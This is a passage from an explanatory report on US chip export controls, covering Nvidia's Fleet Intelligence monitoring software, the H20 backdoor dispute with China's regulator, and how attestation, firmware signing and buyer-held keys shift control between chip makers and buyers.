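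By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final version, according to anonymous sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

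### Nvidia's tracking software

On November 30, 2026, before the law required it, Nvidia announced that it would make neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of GPUs during US government audits, and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia has not disclosed the penalties for refusing.

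Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the customer's server to send operating data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program is open source and can only read data, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, it also uses attestation to check that components are authentic and correctly configured. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

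These precautions address some customer concerns. Customers can read the program's code and confirm what it collects, which they cannot do with the GPU's firmware. But they cannot see what Nvidia does with the data afterward, and a foreign neocloud can no longer decline the software without losing its good standing with Nvidia.

### The H20 dispute

A foreign buyer has reason to worry about features that let a chip's maker verify it remotely. In late July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

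Nvidia denied the backdoor allegations in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post also argues against American proposals to require such features. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the post to David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer.

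The regulator did not publish technical evidence with its accusation, so the public case against the H20 is weak. But the denial is also hard to check because Nvidia's firmware is closed. The dispute came two months after US lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. A Chinese buyer could worry that a later law or firmware update would add a backdoor, even without believing that the H20 already had one.

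Supporters of tracking say buyers could benefit too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early text of the bill, suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. An honest buyer in Malaysia might accept location checks in return for faster delivery, but a buyer in a country the controls are meant to exclude would gain little.

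Several features can give a maker information or influence, and the buyer's ability to refuse differs.

| Feature | What the maker could learn or do | What happens if the buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Learn which chip and firmware an online check concerns | The buyer cannot prove that the chip is genuine |
| Location check | Learn roughly where the chip is | The maker may report suspected smuggling |
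| Monitoring software | Receive operating data regularly | The buyer may lose access to future chips |
| Signed firmware updates | Add a new function, including an off switch | The buyer also goes without security fixes |
| Operating license | Refuse to let the chip run | The chip may not work |

Current law does not require chips to have an operating license. The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate chips, but not to disable them. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a license before connecting. That requirement would be much closer to the remote shutdown that the Chinese regulator described.

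Attestation can have a similar effect without any off switch in the chip. If Nvidia revoked the certificates of a country's GPUs, the chips could still calculate, but they would fail verification, and a key broker that follows Nvidia's revocation list would refuse to send them model weights. A buyer who relies on attestation to compensate for foreign manufacture therefore depends in a new way on the maker and on the government whose laws the maker has to obey.

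### Open designs and buyer-held keys

An accelerator with open firmware and an open root of trust would let a buyer search for a shutdown command instead of relying on the vendor's denial. The buyer could also compile the code and compare its hash with the measurement the chip reports, though neither the search nor the comparison would check the circuits.

Holding the keys would give the buyer control over firmware changes. OpenTitan already lets a chip's owner decide which firmware runs after the first stages. An accelerator that worked this way would not install an update from its maker, including one with an off switch, without the owner's signature. The buyer could also keep its own copy of the certificates and expected values and run its own verifier, so a dispute with the maker would not immediately stop attestation inside its data center.

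This conflicts with both the SL5 draft and export enforcement. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to accept only the manufacturer's firmware, because whoever replaces the firmware can switch off memory isolation and attestation. A government that relies on location checks has the same objection, since a smuggler with the owner's key could install firmware without those checks.

Requiring both signatures would be a reasonable compromise. The maker could not add an off switch without the buyer's approval, and the buyer could not remove a security feature or a location check without the maker's. However, either side could block an urgent fix, and the buyer would need engineers able to review each update. Two signatures would also not prevent the use of an off switch built into the circuits, which would work without an update.
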